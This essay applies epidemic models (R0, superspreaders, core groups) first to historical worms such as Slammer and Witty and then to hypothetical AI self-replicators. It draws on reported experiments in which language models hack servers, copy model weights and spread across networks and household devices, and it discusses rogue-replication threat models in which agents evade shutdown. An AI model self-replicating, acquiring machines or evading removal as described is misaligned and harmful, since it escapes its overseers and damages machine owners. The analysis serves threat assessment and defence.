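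Slides on the same worm, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, give a rate of 280 copies a second for each megabit per second of upload capacity. The average machine therefore had the equivalent of about 14 megabits per second. A machine with 100 megabits per second could infect others a hundred times as fast as a machine with 1.

These figures are enough to predict how fast Slammer grew. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and at least 75,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, so about one copy in 57,000 reached a vulnerable machine. At 4,000 copies a second, an infected machine would find a new victim about every 14 seconds, and the number of infections would double about every 10 seconds. The actual doubling time was about 8.5 seconds, according to the slides.

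This calculation uses only the average speed because Slammer picked addresses at random, so a fast machine was no more likely to be infected than a slow one. In epidemiological terms, the fastest machines were superspreaders but not members of a core group.

Because Slammer chose addresses at random, it also did not spread through human links such as address-book contacts, so the vanishing threshold of scale-free networks does not apply to it. It could get from any infected machine to any vulnerable one in a single step, so a computer was no more important to the epidemic if its owner knew thousands of people.

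How unequal computers are also depends on the program that is spreading.

| Worm | Machines infected | Early doubling time | What limited an infected machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 | 37 minutes | Waiting for replies |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | Connection speed |
| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 at its peak | About 75 minutes | Possibly weak devices, slow connections or the operators' own system |

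Code Red made only about six attempts a second because it spent most of its time waiting for other machines to reply. A faster connection would have done little to speed it up. The same computers could therefore spread Code Red at nearly equal rates but Slammer at very unequal ones.

Most devices infected with Mirai searched for new victims at less than 250 bytes a second, compared with 1.5 million for Slammer. They reported the vulnerable devices they found, and a separate program that the operators ran then infected those devices. Antonakakis and colleagues thought this program might have been the bottleneck. If so, the speed of the epidemic depended on a machine that counts of infected devices would leave out.

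### Clusters that add little

Many infected machines in one place may cause few infections elsewhere. In a message to a mailing list for network engineers, *looking for Slammer infectee access link speeds*, Vern Paxson (2004) pointed out that one machine with Slammer could often fill the connection it shared with its neighbours. When it did, further infections behind that connection added nothing to the spread. If 50 infected machines share a 10-megabit-per-second connection and one infected machine elsewhere has a 100-megabit connection to itself, the cluster has 98% of the infections, but the single machine sends ten times as many copies as the whole cluster.

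The Witty worm, which infected more than 12,000 computers in 75 minutes in March 2004, showed signs of this effect. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, worked out each infected machine's connection speed from the sequence of random addresses it had tried, and compared it with the rate at which its copies got across the internet, which was often much lower. Only 20% of the machines that lost a very high share of their copies were alone in their block of addresses, compared with 50% of those with lower losses. The others had infected neighbours, with which they probably shared a connection.

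About a quarter of the machines infected with Witty had connections of 10 megabits per second, and about half had 100. At full speed, the faster group would have sent 20 times as many copies as the slower one. But this is far from 20% of hosts causing 80% of infections, because the fast machines were about half of the total.

Witty also exposed machines unequally because of a programming error. In each cycle, it tried about 80% of addresses once, 10% twice and 10% never. Of the machines it infected in the first 75 minutes, it had reached half of those at addresses tried twice within 1,000 seconds, but only about a third of those at addresses tried once. This inequality should not have changed R0, however, because the addresses tried twice were scattered evenly over the internet and there is no reason to think that the machines at them were faster.

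Machines that monitored traffic for a whole network were another exception to equal exposure, because a copy of Witty sent to any address on that network could infect them. If they also had unusually fast connections, they would have been the closest thing to a core group, but Kumar and colleagues do not report their speeds separately.

Some clusters of infected machines show only where an epidemic began. The Witty worm infected 135 machines at one American military site, and 110 of them were spreading it within ten seconds of its release. Random spread could not have reached them so quickly, so Kumar and colleagues concluded that the attacker had started from a list of known targets.

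Reconstructing who infected whom is the direct way to find out which machines matter most. Kumar and colleagues showed that this was feasible for the Witty worm, because when a machine became infected, there was only about a 1% chance that two others had tried its address within the same ten seconds. They left the full reconstruction for later work, so their study has no dispersion parameter, k, to compare with those for human diseases.

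### Who has the hardware for AI

Most of the computing power for AI belongs to a few companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google owns the most. The estimates cover specialized data-centre chips, but miss some owners and leave out the graphics cards in home computers, which can run smaller models.

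Who owns a chip is a poor guide to how secure it is, because the owner often doesn't decide what runs on it. Epoch AI notes, for example, that Google uses its chips for its own AI research and other internal work, and also rents them to outside customers. If a customer leaves a rented server open to the internet, the owner's security staff may not be able to prevent it.

Several surveys have counted servers that people left open in this way while running Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who can reach a server can use it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of two security companies, found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scanned the internet daily for a year and found such servers at 152,137 addresses, but only 16,059 were active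 on the last day, in February 2026.

Many of these servers can do very little. By January 2026, about 6,400 servers a day, or roughly 40%, offered a model of only 271 megabytes, small enough to fit on an old phone. In an earlier, smaller survey, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, only 1,500 of 10,600 open servers answered either of two test questions.

Neither of the two large surveys measured hardware directly, but SentinelLABS inferred it from the models on each server. The most common size, found on 26% of servers, was 8–14 billion parameters, and most models were compressed to about four bits, or half a byte, per parameter. A model of that size and format takes up 4–7 gigabytes, which a gaming graphics card can hold. A model with a trillion parameters in the same format would need about 500 gigabytes. But model size is only a rough guide to hardware, since a powerful machine may hold only a small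 model and a weak one may store a large model that it can barely run.

### How long open servers stay up

Open AI servers differ greatly in how long they remain reachable. Half of the addresses that Xu and colleagues found were visible for five days or fewer, but the average was 32 days because 10% were visible for 90 days or more. In SentinelLABS's data, 13% of servers accounted for nearly 76% of all observations, so on average they appeared about 21 times as often as the others. Even if all servers within each of these two groups appeared equally often, CV² would be 3.5.

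This kind of inequality could produce a core, because the same trait would raise both exposure and infectiousness. A slowly spreading program has more chances to infect a server that stays open for months, and more time to spread from it afterwards. The time a server stays open would make little difference to whether it was infected by a program as fast as Slammer, which reached nearly every vulnerable machine within minutes.

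The figures probably exaggerate the real differences. Xu and colleagues counted addresses, and one machine whose address changes every week looks like many short-lived machines. Servers that first appeared near the end of a survey also had less time to be seen.

Poor maintenance does seem to last. For each of five known security flaws, Xu and colleagues took all the addresses with outdated software and checked them again at the end of the study. Between 0.4% and 2.9% of them, depending on the flaw, had been updated to a corrected version. The share of servers with outdated software fell for some flaws, but mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software.

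### Are insecure machines well equipped?

The most commonly infected types of device are mostly not the ones that can run capable AI. Most recent botnet hosts have been routers, cameras and video recorders, which are far too weak to run a capable language model. A program that needed such a model would gain little from infecting the millions of devices in these botnets.

But which machines are insecure depends on the flaw. Slammer exploited an error in database software, and the machines it infected had much faster connections than most homes did in 2003. Witty infected computers that ran a particular company's security products, many of them probably in offices. Similarly, a flaw in software for running AI models would affect only machines that can run at least one model. Machines with more resources can therefore be less vulnerable to one flaw and more vulnerable to another.

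Surveys of open Ollama servers cannot show whether those servers are more or less capable and reliable than average, because they include only machines that are both open and running AI software. SentinelLABS singled out 5,000 servers, 2.9% of those it found, with high capability and an average uptime of 87%. Open servers are better than average if 1% of all Ollama servers are as capable and reliable, but worse if 10% are. The actual percentage is unknown because nobody can scan the protected servers from outside.

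It is also unclear whether the best-equipped open servers stay online the longest. SentinelLABS found that servers on home and telecom networks stored more models on average but were less often running a model, while those at small hosting companies stayed online longer. If storing more models is a sign of better hardware, some of the more powerful machines are available only part of the time, perhaps because they are home computers that their owners switch off at night.

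The surveys differ on how many servers are in homes. SentinelLABS counted 56% on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections, but only 32% on home and telecom networks under a broader classification. Xu and colleagues gave more weight to servers that stayed visible for longer, and found that the five networks with the most observations all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. Ten such companies accounted for 46.7% of all observations. Cheap rented servers often have no graphics card, so these companies may not host most of the open machines that could run a capable model.

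## Could a few insecure, well-equipped machines dominate the spread of AI replicators?

A small set of computers is a core only if AI replicators would die out without it. This requires that machines differ greatly in how much spread they can support, and that the well-equipped ones are easy to break into. Replicators must also be able to reach those machines and stay on them long enough to infect others. Finally, replicators must have no substitute for those machines, such as many weaker ones that together could support as much spread.

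In 2026, three teams published experiments with AI systems that copy models to other machines. Their results are relevant to all of these conditions, although none of the teams was looking for a core.

### Do machines differ enough?

A replicator that carries its own language model can run only on machines with enough memory and processing power. Capable models usually need a GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade Research tested whether models could break into a second machine, copy a model onto it and start it there. The largest model they copied, at about 119 gigabytes, ran on two H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. The smaller ones each ran on a single A100, an older type.

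Weak machines can run only much less capable models. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a model with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model was given a list of three devices it could control, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at the AI company Anthropic with cheap household devices. One experiment split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take 43 minutes. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, Zhou and Freeman estimate that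 2 million such boxes would produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 H100 GPUs. It would then take 50,000 boxes to match one H100. At the measured speed, 2 million boxes would produce only about 52,000 tokens a second, so matching one H100 may take even more boxes.

However, machines probably differ much less in how many others they infect than in computing power. Copying 119 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 16 minutes, no matter how fast the GPU is, and a machine that has already infected every vulnerable machine within reach gains nothing from more speed. But a machine that cannot run the model can't infect others without help from one that can, so for replicators that carry large models, machines do differ enough that a few could dominate the spread.

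### Are the well-equipped machines easier to break into?

A toy model with invented numbers shows why this matters so much. Suppose that 95% of machines are ordinary, with a relative exposure (a) of 1 and an infectiousness (b) of 0.3. The other 5% are well equipped and have an infectiousness of 10. Since R0 = mean(a × b),

R0 = (0.95 × 1 × 0.3) + (0.05 × a × 10) = 0.285 + 0.5a,

where a is now the exposure of a well-equipped machine compared with an ordinary one.

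| Exposure of well-equipped machines | R0 | Their share of early infections | Their share of R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times lower (a = 0.25) | 0.41 | 1% | 30% |
| Equal (a = 1) | 0.79 | 5% | 64% |
| Four times higher (a = 4) | 2.29 | 17% | 88% |

The hardware is the same in every row, but the replicator can keep spreading only in the last one. R0 passes 1 when well-equipped machines are about 43% more exposed than ordinary ones. In the middle row, the well-equipped machines are superspreaders and contribute most of R0, but the replicator still dies out.

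Most of the difference comes from the covariance between exposure and infectiousness. A small part comes from the higher average exposure that results from making some machines more exposed. If all exposures in the last row were scaled down to keep the average at 1, R0 would still be 1.99.

Nobody has measured this covariance for real computers, and the surveys of open AI servers cannot reveal it.

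Wealthy owners do not always have good security. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, points out that security startups have broken into leading AI companies within hours. In July 2026, one of them took control of two employee accounts at OpenAI. But running an unauthorized model on a company's GPUs for days is much harder than logging in to an employee's account once.

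The cheapest devices, though, are often among the least secure. Anthropic's researchers studied household devices because these are generally poorly protected, according to *Anthropic 警告：小型 AI 模型或将具备自我复制能力* (杨, 2026). Many cheap TV boxes never get security updates. If most insecure machines are like these boxes, the covariance is negative.

AI models that find their own ways into machines could change the pattern. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. If such attacks become common, a machine's exposure will depend more on how quickly its owner installs updates. Companies have staff to install them, but may delay updates that would interrupt a long computing job.

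A core could exist even if most well-equipped machines were very secure, because R0 depends on their average exposure. Suppose that nine in ten of the well-equipped machines in the toy model were a quarter as exposed as ordinary ones. The remaining tenth, which is 0.5% of all machines, could raise R0 above 1 if they were a little over 12 times as exposed as ordinary machines. So we can infer little about whether a core exists from the strong security of the large data centres that hold most of the world's AI chips. A core would more likely consist of servers that people rented, set up badly and forgot.

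### Can replicators find them?

Palisade's researchers gave each model the address of a server with a single known type of flaw. The server had no defences, and its software stored a password that gave access to the whole machine, which real web applications rarely do. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model that did the work | Model it copied | Runs that ended in a working copy |
|---|---|---|
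| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The two Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. The companies behind GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 do not release their models' weights, so these models had to copy a Qwen model instead of themselves. The 81% success rate therefore does not carry over to later infections in a chain, because the new machine runs Qwen, which succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts.

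To test whether copies could spread further, the researchers started new runs from machines on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed itself. The success rate fell to 9% for the second machine in the chain and 6% for the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through three more servers in a chain that began in Canada and continued through the United States, Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. This demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

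All these percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to attack. But refusals lower R0, because a copy that refuses infects no other machines. At the third machine, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 327 of 421 runs, and only 6 runs, or 1%, ended in a working copy. Refusals are a weak safeguard, however, because someone who wanted to release a replicator could first train them out of an open-weight model.

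R0 also depends on how many targets an infected machine tries, not only on its success rate per attempt. To infect more than one other machine on average, it must try more than three suitable targets if its success rate is 33%, or about 17 if the rate is 6%. Suitable targets are hard to find, because each must have a powerful enough GPU, be reachable over the internet and have a flaw that the model can exploit. Few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, and Palisade's researchers thought that finding reachable, vulnerable ones was probably the main obstacle to real-world spread, though they did not test this.

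Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts thought it was too soon to panic. One of them, Casanova-Mazet, said the new element was the rate of improvement, since Anthropic's models had gone from 6% to 81% within a year. That is a large gain, even on an easy target. But better models do not make more GPU servers insecure, though they may be able to exploit servers that earlier models could not.

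### Ordinary machines as stepping stones

Many GPU machines are on private networks and cannot be reached directly from the internet. A replicator might still reach them through an ordinary machine on the same network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a worm that could spread this way. The worm used an open-weight language model that fits on one A100 GPU, and the researchers released it on a sealed network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's.

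Five of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs. On the other 28, the worm could not run its own model, so it sent its queries to a model running elsewhere. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, letting the worm spread for seven days each time without human help. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network, in chains of up to seven generations. Single attempts to take full control of a machine succeeded 44% of the time, but when one copy failed, others tried again. Passwords found on one machine sometimes worked on another.

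The worm would stop spreading if every infected machine with a GPU were disabled, because no copy would have a model to consult. Guan and colleagues conclude that the worm has no single point of failure and that disabling any subset of infected machines would not stop it, but the second conclusion is false for a subset that includes all the GPU machines. These machines are a core by definition. They are even more important than the well-equipped machines in the toy model, where ordinary machines could still infect 0.3 others each without them.

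However, this dependence comes from the worm's design, and the main experiments did not test it. To run several networks at once, the researchers supplied all the reasoning from a shared pool of GPUs, so the worm could have continued even if it had never infected a GPU machine. In a separate test on machines with real GPUs, the worm installed a working model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues note that spread might be slower if a worm had to start with a single GPU machine, because many copies would have to share it.

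Every machine on the network had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software or any other active defence. The experiment therefore shows how well the worm could exploit vulnerable machines, but not how often it would find them. It also can't be used to estimate R0. The number of infected machines at first grew by about the same amount each day. The network was small and the copies divided the targets among themselves, which left little room for exponential growth.

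### Can they stay long enough?

How many machines a replicator infects from one host depends on how long it stays there. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. More capable models have since been released, but the 2026 experiments do not show whether they are better at keeping access, because nobody was trying to remove the replicators.

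In Palisade's tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and the researchers cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If every attempt took an hour and 6% succeeded, an infected machine would make 240 attempts in 10 days and infect about 14 others, provided it never ran out of suitable targets. To keep that number below one, owners would have to remove the replicator within about 17 hours. If 81% of attempts succeeded, they would have just over an hour.

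Owners of expensive GPUs have more reason to notice an intruder than owners of TV boxes, because an unauthorized model takes up computing time that somebody is paying for. A replicator also has to transfer very large files, but such transfers are routine in AI work and may not look suspicious.

Faster removal can cancel out the effect of poor security. If owners of the well-equipped machines in the last row of the toy model removed infections four times as quickly, the machines' infectiousness would fall from 10 to 2.5. R0 would fall from 2.29 to 0.79, the same as if these machines were no more exposed than ordinary ones. A forgotten server is dangerous because it is easy to enter and nobody checks it afterwards.

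### Could weaker machines take their place?

Zhou and Freeman considered data-centre GPUs a clear target for replicators, but not a necessary one. They ran a model across 15 TV boxes, which they set up themselves. They also tested whether AI could spread a small model without human help, using eight emulated Android devices on a sealed network. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, had to find each device, copy an 8-billion-parameter model onto it, get that model running and continue to the next. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

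Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the experiments were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that the results do not show self-replication. The second objection is the most serious for the argument about a core. The controlling model, GLM-5.2, made copies of a much weaker model. If those copies cannot infect the next machine without a stronger model's help, their infectiousness on their own is zero. So this experiment, like that of Guan and colleagues, depended on better hardware elsewhere.

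The devices were also easier to break into than many real ones. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) mentions that the tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman called the results an upper bound and said that a full rogue replicator did not yet exist.

They expect the dependence on a larger model to end soon. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps one at a time, but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own models may be possible soon after. This is an extrapolation, and success on an emulated device without a password would not guarantee success on real ones. But if it is right, replicators may stop needing a core of GPU machines within months.

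Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, argues that the threat is less new than it seems. Criminals have infected insecure devices on a large scale without AI. The Kimwolf botnet included more than 2 million devices at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. A language model adds the ability to handle unfamiliar equipment. In Anthropic's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

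Replicators could also get computing power without breaking into machines. In 2024 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, described a threat model called rogue replication, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. An agent with money could rent GPUs, and its spread would then depend more on its income than on how secure other people's machines are. AISI's finding that models were already good at obtaining computing power makes this more plausible.

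AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic's policy at first required stricter safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously. The company made replication only a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds for stricter safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release. These changes reflect the companies' priorities and do not refute METR's scenario.

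A replicator could instead copy only its instructions and use a frontier model over the internet. The LessWrong discussion *personality self replicators* is about agents of this kind. Almost any computer could host one, so well-equipped machines would no longer matter. But the agents would depend on the company that runs the model, which could close their accounts. That dependence is a more concentrated weakness than any core of infected machines, although the company would first have to recognize the agents among its many legitimate customers.

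### Fast and concentrated, or slow and dispersed

A replicator that depends on GPU machines could spread quickly but would soon run out of hosts. If the number of copies doubled every hour, about the pace of Palisade's slower copies, it would reach 16,000 in 14 hours. That is roughly how many open AI servers Xu and colleagues found online on the last day of their survey. In practice, searching for targets and failing to break into them would slow the spread considerably.

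Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator that lives on household devices to have a doubling time of days. At three days per doubling, it would grow from one copy to about 1,000 in 30 days. To occupy 2 million TV boxes, with each copy running on a group of 15, it would need 133,000 copies, which would take about 17 doublings, or seven weeks. Defenders would have more time to respond but far more machines to deal with.

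In the toy model with an R0 of 2.29, defenders could bring R below 1 by securing 64% of the well-equipped machines, or 3.2% of all machines. If every machine contributed equally to the same R0, they would have to secure 56% of all machines. Targeted programmes against gonorrhea have the same advantage, and the same weakness that they only work if the core can be identified. The neglected servers that matter most are also the most likely to be missing from any list of machines that defenders have.

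If the core is on rented servers, hosting companies could shut down the infected ones, even those their customers have forgotten about. A few dozen companies might be able to reach most of the core. No comparable group controls household devices, and Zhou and Freeman point out that a replicator on these devices would have no central point to shut off.

Defenders would still have some ways to limit the spread. Even a compressed model takes up several gigabytes, and an internet provider might notice a TV box sending that much data to other devices. According to 量子位, Zhou and Freeman want defenders to bring R0 below 1, as with an infectious disease. A ban on weak default passwords, like the one Britain has introduced, would help. Such rules mainly affect new devices, so they would take years to reach most homes.

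The two types could also support each other. A replicator that used GPU machines when it could and household devices otherwise would spread fast through the core and survive on household devices after defenders had cleaned up the core. It could then return whenever a new, badly secured GPU server came online. Stopping most of these returns would not be enough if the replicator could keep trying indefinitely, as with an infection that travellers keep importing.

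### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

Unlike a virus, a replicator could look for the hosts that would spread it best, such as machines with GPUs. Those machines could then be heavily exposed even if they were more secure. R0 is 0.41 in the first row of the toy model, where well-equipped machines are four times as hard to break into and replicators try all machines equally often. If replicators made the same number of attempts but only on well-equipped machines, each infected machine would infect 10/4, or 2.5, others. Partial targeting could also be enough, since R0 would pass 1 once each well-equipped machine received about nine times as many attempts as an ordinary one.

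This assumes that replicators can tell from the outside which machines have GPUs and that there are enough such machines to try. If both are true, good security on well-equipped machines might only slow a replicator down.

Replicators can also pass on what they learn. Zhou and Freeman had a 9-billion-parameter model try to get another model running on unfamiliar devices, and gave each new attempt the notes from earlier ones. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. Advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did not help, apparently because the small model could not formulate useful questions.

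This matters most for a replicator just below the threshold. If R0 is 0.8, one infected machine leads to an average of five infected machines, including itself, before the replicator dies out. But if copies improved as much as in that experiment, and infections rose in proportion, R0 could reach 1.5 before the chain ended. Pathogens also adapt, but through random mutations and selection, and one patient's virus cannot send useful information to another's. The experiment covered only one step of replication, so the whole process could improve much less.

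Security updates protect a machine less well than immunity to measles protects a person, because an update that fixes one flaw leaves others open. Guan and colleagues set up three extra machines with flaws that became public only after the worm's model had been trained. Given published information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A machine that is safe from a replicator one week may therefore be vulnerable the next, even if nothing on it has changed.

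The formula for R0 also assumes that each infected host spreads the infection by itself. A single TV box cannot run a model with 26 billion parameters, so it could not spread the infection alone, but 15 boxes together might. The group would then be the host, and a replicator could spread only where it could infect enough boxes with good connections to one another. Zhou and Freeman's boxes shared a local network, but few homes have 15 boxes, and boxes in different homes would have to exchange data over slower connections.

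Such groups would also be fragile. Each box in the experiment held a different part of the model, so losing any one of them would stop the group until the replicator found a replacement. If each box had a 2% chance of being switched off on a given day, a group of 15 would lose at least one on 26% of days. Spare copies of each part would solve this but require more boxes. A single GPU server doesn't need to coordinate with other machines, so replicators have a reason to prefer well-equipped machines even when they could manage without them.
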